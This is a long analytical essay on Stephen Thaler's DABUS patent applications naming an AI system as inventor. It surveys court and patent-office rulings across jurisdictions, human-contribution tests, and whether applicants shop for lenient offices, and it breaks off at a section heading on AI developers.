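South Africa's patent office granted Thaler a patent on an application that openly named a machine as the inventor. The patent stands until it lapses or a court revokes it, and the grant shows that such an application can get through at least one office. But the office gave no reasons. It may have concluded that South African law allows machine inventors, or an official may merely have checked that the applicant had filled in the inventor's box.

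No South African court has ruled on the matter, so it is unclear whether the patent would survive a competitor's request for revocation. The grant also does not show that the container is inventive or that accession gives Thaler good title. Formal acceptance may mean little, because according to the project, Saudi Arabia's office first accepted the application and later rejected it.

The South African grant has not persuaded foreign judges either. When Thaler mentioned it to the Federal Circuit, the court replied that the South African office had not been interpreting the American Patent Act. Intepat reports that the US patent office has since gone further with its November 2025 guidance, which bars an American application from claiming the priority date of a foreign one that names an AI system as sole inventor.

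### The cases still open

In its update of 6 March 2026, the project listed seven applications as under appeal or awaiting examination. The Indian application has moved furthest since then. After the refusal in April, Thaler appealed to the Delhi High Court. On 30 July, the court gave the patent office six weeks to reply and scheduled the case for 18 September 2026.

The Canadian Patent Office's commissioner issued *Thaler, Stephen L. (Re)* (2025) on 5 June 2025, and Thaler took the decision to the Federal Court that December. He wants the court to declare DABUS an inventor and himself the owner of its output, instead of sending the case back to the commissioner. *DABUS down, not done* considers this request unlikely to succeed in full. His Korean case has been with that country's Supreme Court since 18 June 2024. New Zealand's Court of Appeal was due to hear him on 24 February 2026, and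 the project still listed that appeal as pending in March.

China's patent office refused Thaler's application and confirmed the refusal on re-examination. According to ip fray's *China’s top court reinforces human-inventor rule*, a challenge is pending before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. Thaler's chances there look poor. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that examination guidelines in force since 1 January 2026 expressly require a natural person and bar applicants from listing an AI system's name. In a separate case, China's Supreme People's Court tied inventorship to a natural person's technical contribution, according to Mondaq's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Public Decision Defining China's Inventorship Standard*.

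Brazil's office has rejected the application, and an appeal is pending. In Singapore the application is still waiting for its initial examination.

### Is there a global split?

The project says its filings had different outcomes partly because countries treat inventorship differently. The table lists the main decisions on whether DABUS could be the inventor.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Date | Outcome | Ground |
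|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office | 28 July 2021 | Granted | No reasons given; formalities check only |
| Australia | Federal Court (Justice Beach) | 30 July 2021 | Accepted, later reversed | An inventor can be a thing that invents; its owner has the best claim |
| Australia | Full Federal Court | 13 April 2022 | Refused, final | The right to a patent must start with a human inventor |
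| EPO | Legal Board of Appeal | 21 December 2021 | Refused, final | An inventor needs legal capacity; owning a machine gives no right to a patent |
| United States | Federal Circuit | 5 August 2022 | Refused, final | "Individual" means a human being |
| New Zealand | High Court | 17 March 2023 | Refused, under appeal | The 2013 Act does not provide for non-human inventors |
| China | Patent office | 2023 | Refused, court challenge pending | An inventor must be a natural person |
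| United Kingdom | Supreme Court | 20 December 2023 | Refused, final | DABUS is not a person; accession does not cover inventions |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court | 16 May 2024 | Refused, under appeal | The statute refers to humans; no rule gives the owner title |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court | 30 January 2025 | Refused, final | The right to a patent arises only from a human's invention |
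| Canada | Commissioner of Patents | 5 June 2025 | Refused, under appeal | No valid inventor; "a radical departure" from the law's intended meaning |
| India | Patent office | 15 April 2026 | Refused, under appeal | DABUS cannot hold or transfer rights; the container is also obvious |

The Japanese judgment became final on 4 March 2026, when the country's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal, as SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law institute, reports.

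Germany and Switzerland are missing from the table because the project counts them as successes for a different reason. Courts in both countries let a patent application proceed with Thaler named as inventor, an approach that failed in Britain and at the EPO. Neither court accepted a machine as inventor, so both decisions count as refusals on the question of whether DABUS can be named.

The seven jurisdictions with a final, reasoned ruling on the question all require a human inventor: Australia, the EPO, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The project also reports final refusals in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. Six more refusals, in Brazil, Canada, China, India, New Zealand and South Korea, are open to appeal, and Singapore has yet to decide. Thaler has won one reasoned judgment, which five judges unanimously reversed, and one patent, which was granted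 without reasons. So the offices have produced different results, but the courts are not split on whether a machine can be an inventor.

The count overstates how independently the courts reached the same result. Mondaq's *DABUS appeal denied in New Zealand* notes that New Zealand's Act defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". This is nearly the British wording, so it is not very surprising that judges in the two countries agree. Japan's ruling is better evidence of independent agreement, because Thaler argued that Japan's statute lacks the provisions that limit who can own an invention in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and he still lost.

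## How much a human must contribute to an AI-made invention

Courts will not accept a machine as an inventor, so an applicant with an AI-made invention has to name a human. The current disagreement is over which human qualifies. If an AI system did so much of the work that no human qualifies, nobody can patent the result, however useful it is.

Several of the recent decisions address only what a patent office will accept on its form, not what a person must have done to be the inventor.

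### Conception in the United States

Under American law, inventorship depends on who conceived the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) restated this test in November 2025 in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which defines conception as forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The person must have a particular solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan. The solution must cover every feature that the patent claims and be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research or experimentation. The person must also be able to describe it in detail, since otherwise they can't prove later what they had in mind.

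That definition comes from court decisions of the 1980s and 1990s. In 2025 the office changed how it applies the definition to AI. In February 2024 it had borrowed the Pannu factors from a 1998 case on joint inventors. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), these factors require an inventor to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice, to make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention, and to do more than explain what the field already knows. A person who met these conditions could be the inventor even if an AI system had supplied much of the rest.

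The USPTO withdrew that guidance entirely. It now reasons that the Pannu factors only determine which of several people are joint inventors. Because an AI system is not a person, the factors do not apply when one human works with AI, and the examiner should ask whether that human conceived the invention. If several humans are involved, the factors still apply among them.

The current approach is stricter on paper than the 2024 one. Suppose a chemist gives a model a well-chosen problem and gets back a molecule with an unexpected ring. Under the 2024 approach, choosing the problem and testing the answer might have been a significant contribution. Now, to be the inventor, the chemist must have had a definite idea of the molecule, including the ring. The chemist presumably formed that idea by reading the output, but reading a colleague's finished design doesn't make someone its inventor.

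Other passages in the guidance favour the chemist. The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and accepts that they may "generate ideas" and still be tools. If the ring came from a tool, perhaps the chemist invented all of it. In *USPTO、AI 支援発明者認定の新ガイダンスを公表し、２０２４年ガイダンスを全面撤回*, the American patent attorney Osha considers the law unclear where the person only entered a prompt. Osha thinks it also matters what people do with the output, such as whether they notice something unexpected in it, test it or improve it.

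For a plant patent, the inventor must have contributed to the plant's creation, as well as noticed that it was unique and reproduced it. The USPTO applies this rule to plants that people develop with AI. Plant patents fall under a separate part of the statute, but the rule suggests that recognizing a good AI output may not be enough to qualify as an inventor.

The guidance is for examiners and does not bind courts. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* notes that it does not change existing precedent. The USPTO also presumes that the people an applicant names are the true inventors, so inventorship may not be closely examined until a competitor challenges the patent in court.

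### Influence on the result in Germany

German law has a looser standard, which requires a causal contribution. The leading ruling is the Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (X ZB 5/22, 11 June 2024). It held that a person can be the inventor if their contribution "significantly influenced the overall success", even if an AI system found the solution. The contribution need not be inventive in itself. The court took this test from its earlier cases on human co-inventors, which exclude only contributions that did not influence the solution and work done on another person's instructions.

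The court didn't say how much influence is significant. It listed activities that German scholars argue about: making, owning or possessing the system, programming or training it specially, starting the search, and checking and choosing among the results. It didn't decide which of these are enough, because it thought some human contribution could always be found. In its view, no system known to current science searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.

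The court has not shown that some human influence is enough to make a person an inventor. Such influence is hard to dispute, since somebody always builds the AI system and switches it on. But a person can prepare a system without significantly influencing a particular result, much as a teacher prepares pupils without writing their books. To conclude that the person is an inventor, the court needs either a very low threshold or more facts about the invention. The literature it cited on this point dates from 2019 to 2023, before large teams of AI agents could work for hours on a loosely stated goal.

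The decision was about wording. Thaler had offered four versions in order of preference, and the court rejected the ones that named DABUS or nobody as inventor. It also rejected a version that named Thaler on the form but added to the description that DABUS had created the invention, because a reader couldn't tell whether Thaler was describing a tool or withdrawing his claim to be the inventor. The court accepted the version that named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, since this made DABUS a means he had used.

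So Thaler may be named as inventor on the German form, but the court did not find that he was the inventor. In principle, the German office does not check whether such a statement is true, and the court held that nobody could verify Thaler's legal assessment during the application procedure. Anyone who claims to be the true inventor can demand the patent in separate proceedings. Thaler had not yet requested an examination of whether the container deserved a patent.

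The outcome also fits poorly with one reason the lower German court gave for refusing to name machines, which was that the right to be named honours the inventor and a machine has no use for honour. Someone who insists that the machine did the inventing can now receive that honour.

### Data, training and recognition in Switzerland

In *B-2532/2024* (26 June 2025), the Swiss Federal Administrative Court decided that Thaler was the inventor. The judges first reviewed scholars' views. Some scholars would name the person who combines the data sets and designs how they are collected, and others the user who sets the system a problem. Most would name whoever sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. The judges found the majority view understandable, because patentability depends on the result rather than how it was reached, and people can patent things they discover by accident.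 They were not persuaded that paying for the system should count.

They left the exact threshold largely open, but thought it natural that a person who influences the AI process through several relevant contributions should count as at least a co-inventor.

To apply this to Thaler, the judges needed to know what he had done, so they asked him for more evidence after a hearing in October 2024. Both sides accepted that he had helped to supply data and train DABUS, and that he had sent the result to his patent attorneys, but they disagreed about whether DABUS could have worked without further human input. The Swiss patent office called that technically impossible but did not explain which human steps were missing from Thaler's account. The judges also had doubts but left the point undecided.

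There is little evidence that Thaler recognised the invention. He said in a written statement that DABUS turned its output into natural language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". The Swiss court concluded that he had received finished solutions and realised for himself that they were worth protecting, and it treated him as an inventor partly for that reason. But he could have forwarded the text without judging what was in it. He had also denied recognising the inventions in his British and European filings, where he maintained that the machine, and no person, identified what was new and important about them.

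The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), states the test more simply than the judgment. A person qualifies as the inventor if they contribute substantially to the AI process, recognise the outcome as a patentable invention and apply for the patent. The judgment does not require the inventor to apply, and such a requirement would be strange, since employers routinely apply for patents on what their employees invent.

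The judges told the patent office to resume its examination with Thaler as inventor. They also charged him five-sixths of the court costs because he had obtained only his third choice.

### Britain leaves the threshold open

Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court in December 2023, Thaler filed a new form naming himself as inventor. The form was for a divisional application, which an applicant splits off from an earlier application, normally to keep the earlier date. He attached an addendum stating that DABUS had conceived the inventions and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria".

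In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, which the High Court decided on 1 September 2025, the judge asked only whether Thaler's statement of inventorship was "obviously defective". He gave the example of an applicant who names himself and Dr X as inventors, then adds that Dr X devised the invention and that he is merely Dr X's employer. The office can see that mistake without investigating. The judge held that Thaler's addendum had likewise identified DABUS, not Thaler, as the deviser.

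Thaler had argued that any of four things might make him an inventor: designing or training the system, causing it to generate the invention, owning the system, or being the first person to appreciate its output. He said he could reasonably believe that he qualified because no British court had ruled on this. The judge declined to discuss what contribution is sufficient and noted that the American, German and Swiss materials arose under different legislation. British law may well have room for a human inventor in such cases, since the Supreme Court had remarked that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor using DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

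On 21 November 2025 the same judge refused permission to appeal, in a second judgment also called *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. Thaler now proposed that the inventor is whoever "caused something which had never been made before to be made". By that definition, anyone who starts a machine is the inventor of whatever it produces. The judge saw no real prospect that an appeal would succeed, though Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

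### Korea, Japan, China and India

South Korea's patent office has gone further than the others in telling examiners to check whether the named inventor is genuine. *AI patent applications require meaningful human creative contribution* (이, 2026) describes a guide, announced by the office in June 2026, that requires a substantive human contribution to the creative process. Someone who gives an AI system general instructions and files the output unchanged has no right to a patent, and a patent granted on that basis can be invalidated. An examiner who has reason to doubt that there is a genuine inventor may ask for evidence, such as a research notebook or an inventor's confirmation.

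This leaves a wide middle ground, such as cases where someone writes detailed instructions but changes nothing afterwards. Korea's worry about false inventors also predates the guide and extends beyond AI. According to Managing IP's *Amended rules in Korea regarding inventorship*, some applicants used to add people who had contributed nothing after the patent office announced that it would grant the patent, so the rules now limit late corrections.

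Japan is still studying the matter. In a 2026 study, the Japan Patent Office distinguishes products that people develop with the help of AI, such as a medicine, from inventions that an AI system generates autonomously. Studies in this series inform possible reforms and are not instructions to examiners. In China, the Supreme People's Court looks for a technical contribution by a natural person, which suggests that owning or paying for a system would not be enough. India's refusal of April 2026 does not specify what a human would have to do.

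The five largest patent offices (American, Chinese, European, Japanese and Korean) are comparing their approaches. In Tokyo in June 2026, they reviewed progress on a study of AI inventorship, according to the Korean Ministry of Intellectual Property's *IP5 Offices Agreed to Strengthen Joint Responses to IP Issues in the AI Era* (2026).

### Five attempts at the European Patent Office

Thaler also changed his approach at the EPO, filing a divisional application for the container. The examining division refused it in November 2024, and he lost his appeal on 5 February 2026 in the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0528/25* (2026).

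The board's opening remarks were encouraging for people who invent with AI. The European Patent Convention does not exclude AI-generated inventions, but it requires the inventor to be a person with legal capacity, so these inventions could never be patented if no human could qualify. The board added that developing an invention with AI takes some human input, so it is possible in principle to find people who made a causal contribution and can be inventors.

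The blog Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026) points out that the board wrote "legally capable person" rather than "human". It speculates that a company, or one day an AI agent with legal capacity under some national law, might qualify. This seems unlikely, because the board referred to "natural persons" when it explained who could have made the causal contribution, and it relied on a rule that requires the inventor's family name and given names.

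Thaler's difficulty was with his own paperwork. He put five versions to the board, each in case it rejected the one before.

Thaler's preferred version combined a form naming him as inventor with the same kind of addendum he had used in Britain. The addendum said that DABUS "conceived" the invention and that he was not an inventor under traditional criteria. The board found the two documents contradictory, so it couldn't tell whom he was naming. Thaler objected that the form named him alone, because he had left the box for additional inventors blank. The board replied that the addendum, which he had headed "Designation of Inventor", was part of the form.

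In the next two versions he dropped the admission about traditional criteria and wrote that he had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention. Both versions still credited DABUS with conceiving it and identifying what was new in it, which the board called "the core work of an inventor", so they failed for the same reason.

Thaler then submitted the sentence that the Federal Court of Justice had accepted, in the original German. This also failed, largely because of the form he used. That EPO form is for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one. The German form also covers an applicant who is the sole inventor, and on it Thaler had stated that the inventor and applicant were the same person. On the EPO's form, the board could not rule out that the extra words made the machine a co-inventor.

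The last form gave Thaler's name and did not mention DABUS. He filed it on 12 January 2026, more than five months after the board had sent him its preliminary opinion. The board admits changes at that stage only in exceptional circumstances, and it found none. At the earlier hearing, the chairman of the examining division had twice invited Thaler to file a new version, and he had declined. The board did not deny that the last form might have solved the inventorship problem, but it refused to consider the form.

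The EPO has therefore not decided how much human contribution is enough. The board said that settling the matter was not its task in this case. The German court did not have to resolve the question to decide its own case. The board's summary of that ruling, that the type or intensity of the human contribution "was not of decisive importance", could be misread as meaning that any contribution is enough.

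### Three cases under four sets of rules

The tests lead to different results as the human's role shrinks. A person might frame a precise problem and select among the AI's outputs. An owner might run a machine that has had only general training and recognise that it has produced something useful. Or a company might give a large team of AI agents a broad goal and wait for results.

Suppose the company asks several hundred agents to search DNA databases for useful enzymes, and a day later they report a new one.

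The table applies the four sets of rules to these facts. The entries are predictions, except the Swiss entry for the owner, which follows the DABUS ruling.

| Facts | United States | Germany | Switzerland | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person frames a precise problem and selects among outputs | Inventor if they had a settled idea of every claimed feature; doubtful if they only picked a finished design | Probably an inventor, since the problem and the choice both shaped the result | Probably an inventor, having set the task and recognised the result | The form may name them; threshold undecided |
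| An owner runs a generally trained machine and recognises the result | Probably not an inventor, because the machine supplied the definite idea | The form may name them; whether they are the inventor is open | Inventor if they also helped with data and training, as Thaler did; otherwise open | The form may name them if the file does not credit the machine with conceiving the invention; threshold undecided |
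| A large team of agents pursues a broad goal | Probably no inventor, unless people worked out the particular solution | Anyone who significantly influenced the result; setting a broad goal may be too little | Probably someone who made several contributions and recognised the result | Anyone who made a causal contribution, in principle; threshold undecided |

Legal systems differ most in how they treat the machine's owner. A US court that took the definition of conception literally would ask what the owner had in mind before the machine produced its answer, and the owner might have had nothing particular in mind. The Swiss judges accepted an owner who contributed at the end, provided that he had also helped to prepare the machine.

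Thaler built, trained, owned and used DABUS himself. With a commercial model, the developer supplies the data and training, while a customer sets the task and recognises the result. The Swiss court didn't explain how to divide the credit between them. If training counts towards inventorship, the developer's engineers might claim a share in inventions they have never heard of. If only recognition counts, the customer gets all the credit, even where the model did nearly all the work.

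Another problem in the imagined enzyme search is finding out what people did. The company might advertise the enzyme as the agents' own discovery, even though its staff chose which databases to search and which leads to follow. More human guidance would make the find less impressive as a feat of AI, but it would also make it easier to identify a human who contributed enough to count as an inventor. If the agents took the decisive idea from an outside biologist's notes, that biologist might have the better claim, despite never having run the search.

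If nobody yet knew what the enzyme did, that would be a separate obstacle in the United States, where conception requires an idea of an operative invention and how to apply it.

### The candour problem

Patent offices mostly rely on what applicants tell them. Under its rules, the EPO does not verify whether the named inventor is the right one, and the German and American offices take a similar starting position. When Lord Kitchin asked in the UK Supreme Court what would have happened if Thaler had named himself, the patent office's lawyer answered that the office would not have objected. The office does not check whether a colleague was the real inventor, or even whether the named person exists. In 2025 the High Court judge agreed that an applicant who had kept quiet about the machine would have had no trouble.

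An application can therefore fail because the applicant disclosed that an AI made the invention, when it would have succeeded if the applicant had said nothing. Thaler complained in the High Court that this penalised him for being transparent. The judge replied that he had to decide on the statements in front of him, but suggested that a duty to declare AI-generated inventions might be worth considering.

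For most applicants, however, the problem is smaller than Thaler's experience suggests. The German court accepted a form that mentioned DABUS, and the EPO has said that applicants may add information about a machine's part. Thaler failed when he gave DABUS the whole of the inventor's role and then named someone else. A chemist who used a model to find a molecule, and who contributed enough to count as an inventor, can truthfully name herself as the inventor and mention the model. Under the German approach, she can do so even if she believes that the machine made the main contribution.

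If no human did enough to meet the local test, an applicant who admits this gets no patent, while one who conceals it may get a patent that lasts until somebody uncovers the truth. Korea's guide partly closes this gap, but its examiners need a reason for doubt before they ask for a notebook, and an applicant who doesn't mention AI gives them less reason.

An applicant who stays silent about an AI's role also takes a risk, because a false declaration of inventorship is punishable in the United States. Thaler told the EPO board that this was an important reason for his explanations. The risk is hard to confine to one country, because the USPTO accepts the priority date of a foreign application only if the foreign and US applications name at least one natural person in common. An applicant who names the machine's owner as sole inventor under Germany's looser test, and wants to keep the German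 priority date in the United States, must be prepared to declare there that the owner conceived the invention.

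## Did anyone shop for a lenient patent office?

Someone who has made an invention with AI could, in principle, file only in the most lenient countries. South Africa has granted a patent that names a machine as inventor, and courts in Germany and Switzerland have let Thaler name himself instead. If applicants were shopping for leniency, they would file mostly in such countries and avoid strict ones. Other owners of AI systems would have filed in South Africa after it granted Thaler's patent in July 2021. They would also be selling licences or suing competitors, since there is little reason to seek out a lenient office for a patent that earns nothing.

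Thaler's team has published enough about its filings to test these predictions fairly well. There is much less public information about companies.

### Where Thaler filed

He does not seem to have chosen countries for their leniency. He applied to all five of the largest patent offices, which receive about 85% of the world's applications, according to PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026). All five have refused to accept DABUS as an inventor.

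The Artificial Inventor Project itself mentions countries with looser rules on inventors. Austria, like Israel, does not require an applicant to disclose an inventor, and Cyprus and Monaco have reported that they allow companies to be inventors. Thaler applied in Israel, but the project lists no application to the national offices of Austria, Cyprus or Monaco. The team may have learned about these rules only after it had chosen its countries. Even so, someone shopping for a lenient office would probably have first checked which offices don't require an inventor to be disclosed.

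The Artificial Inventor Project's team page lists at least one unpaid lawyer or law firm for each of the 18 jurisdictions where Thaler filed. He may have filed where lawyers volunteered, but the project could equally have picked the countries first and then recruited lawyers for them.

Thaler's filings in strict countries are weaker evidence of his aims than they seem, because his lawyers worked for free. A paying client who files where refusal is likely presumably wants something besides a patent, such as a ruling. Thaler risked little more than official fees and his time, so he could afford to file nearly everywhere even if a patent was all he wanted.

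Thaler's openness about the machine is also ambiguous, because anyone who wants a patent office to accept a machine as inventor has to mention the machine, whether the aim is a test case or an easy patent. But he mentioned it even in countries such as Britain, where he would have been better off leaving it out.

A firm that only wants the benefit of a lenient rule would accept a quiet deal from a regulator. The closest Thaler came to being offered one was when the EPO's examining division invited him to file a new version of the form, and he declined. In January 2026 he belatedly filed a plain form naming only himself, so by then he was apparently willing to accept a patent that did not credit the machine, at least as a last resort.

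### Tactics within the campaign

The team made a tactical choice to go to Britain first, because the office there could assess the inventions before asking who had made them. The UK Supreme Court recorded that the British applications of October and November 2018 named no inventor, and the European Patent Office's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021) describes the same omission in the parallel filings. Thaler told the two offices about DABUS a day apart in July 2019. By then, according to the project, the British office had given its favourable preliminary view.

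This order is useful in a test case because, once an office has found the inventions new and inventive, the inventor's name is the main thing left to argue about. Abbott (2019) wrote in WIPO's magazine that both offices had found the applications patentable, as far as they could tell before publication. *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination* (IPWatchdog, 2021) reports that, after the South African grant, he cited the same findings in reply to the objection that South Africa does no substantive examination. But starting in Britain did not get Thaler a more lenient rule on who can be an inventor.

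The South African grant also depended on procedure. Abbott told IPWatchdog that the South African office had issued the patent, as required, on the basis of the international application, which listed DABUS. He argued that the British office had the same obligation, and said the team had just filed a new British application based on the international one. The team was therefore trying in Britain an argument that seemed to have worked in South Africa. The argument has had little success since. A Korean court rejected a version of it, and the project now lists Britain among the jurisdictions where Thaler has no appeal left. An article on the South African site TechCentral argues that even the South African office had no such obligation and should have rejected the application.

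Thaler also obtained a German utility model in 2022. This is a lesser right than a patent, and the German office registers it without checking whether the invention is new or inventive. Of all his filings, this one looks most like choosing the easier route. But he was also pursuing a full German patent, and he took that case to the Federal Court of Justice.

After that court accepted a form naming him as the person who had prompted DABUS, Thaler submitted the same wording to the EPO, in German. He argued that a refusal would conflict with the German and Swiss decisions. Thaler was trying to get a stricter office to adopt a lenient rule, whereas a firm engaged in arbitrage moves its activity to where the rule is already lenient.

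In *T 0528/25*, the EPO board used the phrase "forum shopping" to mean choosing which level of the EPO decides a request first, not choosing between countries. The board would not admit the plain form Thaler filed in January 2026 because he could have given it to the examining division. If applicants could hold back a request until the appeal, they could choose to have the board decide it first.

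There is little sign that Thaler has used the South African patent commercially. Tech Monitor pointed out in 2021 that he could sue anyone selling the invention in South Africa. The project's record of its cases lists disputes over whether offices should grant patents, but no licence, product or infringement suit.

Test-case litigation explains this pattern better than shopping for a lenient office does, although the team readily used any procedure that helped. Critics have seen the project similarly. The Australian patent blog Patentology (2020) complained that Abbott starts from a policy argument, wants the law adapted to serve it, and accepts Thaler's account of DABUS at face value to advance the project.

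### Whether companies followed

IPWatchdog's founder, Gene Quinn, was not surprised by the South African grant and told readers to be ready for more. A law-firm note on Mondaq, written after the USPTO revised its guidance in November 2025, refers to an "increasing number of foreign applications" that list AI systems under "permissive foreign regimes". No published count seems to support the claimed increase. It is also unclear which regimes these are, since the DABUS patent in South Africa is still the only well-known grant of its kind.

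Somebody could count the applications that list an AI system as an inventor by searching international applications, which WIPO publishes with the inventors' names. The Artificial Inventor Project's own application was the first published one to list an AI system, according to the project's *The first time an AI has been listed as an inventor*. Applicants filed 3.7 million patent applications worldwide in 2024, by the WIPO figure that PYMNTS cites, so even 370 a year that list an AI system would be only one in ten thousand.

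Nobody seems to have studied whether inventorship rules affect where companies file, but general filing patterns suggest that companies care more about the size of the market than about how easily they can get a patent. Most applications go to five large offices that examine whether an invention is new and inventive. South Africa does not examine this for any invention, including those by humans, and it would be one of the busiest offices in the world if easy grants attracted applicants. This evidence is rough, because many applicants file at home without comparing countries.

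Drugs found with AI, such as the lung drug rentosertib, would allow a clearer test. Drug companies tend to seek patents in many countries, so a researcher could compare the inventors they name in each one. A company shopping for a lenient office might name its chemists in strict countries and its AI system in lenient ones. If it names the same chemists everywhere, it is not exploiting the difference in rules.

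Lawyers have had good reason to advise clients against copying Thaler. Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor*, written soon after the South African grant and Justice Beach's ruling in Australia, recommended that applicants continue to list individuals as inventors. The firm noted that anyone can ask South Africa's Court of the Commissioner of Patents to revoke the DABUS patent, possibly on the ground that Thaler, who says he is not the inventor, had no right to apply for it.

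### Losing the priority date in the United States

An applicant who names an AI system as the sole inventor in a lenient country can also lose the priority date in the United States, because the USPTO does not accept it from such an application. If the foreign application lists both a human and a machine, the applicant can keep the earlier date by leaving the machine off the American form.

Suppose a company files in South Africa in January and names only its AI system as inventor. In June a competitor independently publishes the same idea. In December the company files in the United States and names one of its engineers. If the American application can validly claim priority from the South African filing, the examiner would treat it as filed in January, before the competitor's publication. Otherwise it dates from December, and the publication defeats it. Rich and Borella (2025) warn that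 applicants in this position effectively lose their earlier filing date.

The company could get around this by filing in the United States first, with the engineer as inventor, and naming the machine only in a later South African application. But anyone who challenged the American patent could then show the court that the company had told South Africa's patent office a machine made the invention.

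### What the South African patent is worth

The sums involved make shopping for a lenient patent office unattractive even without the American rule. As an invented example, suppose that secure patents on an invention would be worth 100 worldwide, of which South Africa accounts for 0.5. Because an AI system did much of the work, there is a 20% risk that the company's patents turn out to be invalid if it names an engineer as inventor. If it names the machine, only South Africa grants a patent. Assume, in favor of this option, that the South African patent is completely safe.

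| Inventor named | Expected value, before costs |
|---|---|
| The machine everywhere | 0.5 |
| An engineer everywhere | 80 |
| The machine in South Africa, an engineer elsewhere | 80.1, less any harm to the other patents |

Naming the engineer as the inventor everywhere is worth 160 times as much as naming the machine everywhere. Naming the machine would be the better choice only if patents naming the engineer had a more than 99.5% risk of being invalid.

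The mixed strategy in the last row comes closest to arbitrage, which pays only if s × G > M + L. G, the gain if the lenient rule applied everywhere, is 20, because the company could then name the machine and avoid the 20% risk. South Africa's share of that gain, s, is 0.005, so s × G is only 0.1. M is the expense of treating one country differently, and L is any loss of value in strict countries. If the South African form raised the risk to the other patents from 20% to just 20.1%, the resulting loss would cancel nearly all of the 0.1 gain.

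Even with quite different figures, naming the machine everywhere would probably be worth less than naming an engineer. If a company sold equipment for deep gold mines and South Africa accounted for 60 of the 100, naming the machine everywhere would be worth 60, compared with 80 for naming an engineer. Naming the machine would be the better choice only if lenient countries together made up more than 80 of the 100, which would require several large economies to change their law.

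The calculation assumes that an engineer has a plausible claim to be the inventor. If no human did enough to qualify, the risk of invalidity could be close to 100%, and a false declaration would be a crime in some countries. An honest company would then have to choose between a South African patent worth 0.5 and no patent.

### Precedent and local leverage

A patent with almost no commercial value might still be worth having if it changed the law elsewhere. Abbott told Tech Monitor in 2021 that the South African grant would pressure other jurisdictions, because an invention might now have protection in one country but not another. He also called it a "signal to industry" at a time when the United States, Britain, Europe and China were competing to have AI-friendly policies.

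Despite five years of that pressure, no court has accepted a machine as inventor since Justice Beach's short-lived ruling. This is unsurprising, because patent treaties leave each country free to ignore grants made elsewhere, and the South African office gave no reasons that a foreign judge could adopt. The grant brought the campaign publicity, which may have mattered more to Abbott's team than any licence fee. A company has little reason to file for the sake of precedent, since a change in the law would help its competitors just as much.

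A better argument is that even a weak patent can deter a South African manufacturer from copying a product, because challenging the patent in court costs money. But the company could get the same leverage by naming an engineer as the inventor, since the South African office would not examine the invention in that case either. Naming the machine only gives the manufacturer another ground for having the patent revoked.

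The leverage might be worth more to someone who held many patents. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises the possibility that a capable AI system could generate and screen very large numbers of patentable molecules, materials or processes. Christopher Markou, who studies AI and law at the University of Cambridge, told Tech Monitor that the owner of thousands of speculative patents could sue people who infringed one by accident. Abbott replied that the law already has safeguards against this and that the benefit of more useful inventions would outweigh the risk. An office that does no substantive examination would be a natural place to collect such patents. Even there, the owner would do better to name a human inventor if someone could plausibly claim to be one.

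### Silence and secrecy

The easiest way around the inventorship rules is to name a human and not mention the machine. Patent offices will rarely check, so the applicant doesn't have to choose a particular country. Abbott wrote in 2019 that people had claimed since at least the 1980s to hold patents on AI-generated inventions, but that nobody had disclosed the AI's role in such an application. Some of the earliest applicants said their attorneys had advised them to list themselves as inventors. In a letter to WIPO, Abbott complained that the current system encourages people to list themselves falsely.

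An engineer who contributed enough to be the inventor can honestly leave out the software, and usually has no more duty to mention it than to mention a microscope. If nobody contributed enough, naming the engineer breaks the rule, so it is evasion rather than arbitrage. A false name has a practical advantage over looking for a lenient patent office, because the same name can work in every country at once.

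The law firm Gowling WLG expects that competitors may later attack patents and applications by arguing that an AI system was the real inventor. Rich and Borella advise applicants to keep records of their prompts and the system's responses as evidence that a human was in control. The same records could invalidate a patent if they show that an engineer typed one sentence and accepted the answer.

Silence also limits what a count of applications that name AI systems can show. A low number might mean that few companies have inventions no human can claim, or that companies with such inventions keep quiet about how they made them.

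A company can also keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. It then does not have to name an inventor, get a patent office's approval, or publish a description for competitors to study. Publication may be getting riskier. *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026) discusses "super-fast followers", competitors that can quickly analyse a published invention and file patents on related drug candidates.

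How well secrecy works depends on the invention. A company could hide a manufacturing process for decades, but anyone who buys Thaler's container can see its shape, and a chemist can work out what is in a pill. A trade secret also gives no protection against a competitor who independently makes the same invention, which is more likely if the competitor has a similar AI system. But in the hypothetical example, secrecy would need to preserve only a little more than 0.5 of the 100 to be worth more than the South African patent.

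## What AI developers have done when rules differed between places

A South African patent gave Thaler rights in one small market. An AI developer may gain more from a lenient jurisdiction than Thaler did, because it can sometimes do the work in one place and use the result everywhere. Developers facing a strict rule have moved an activity elsewhere, trained models abroad, kept products off the market or warned that they might leave. Only some of these responses are arbitrage, and developers often had mixed reasons for them.

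### Moving the activity: Uber and Waymo

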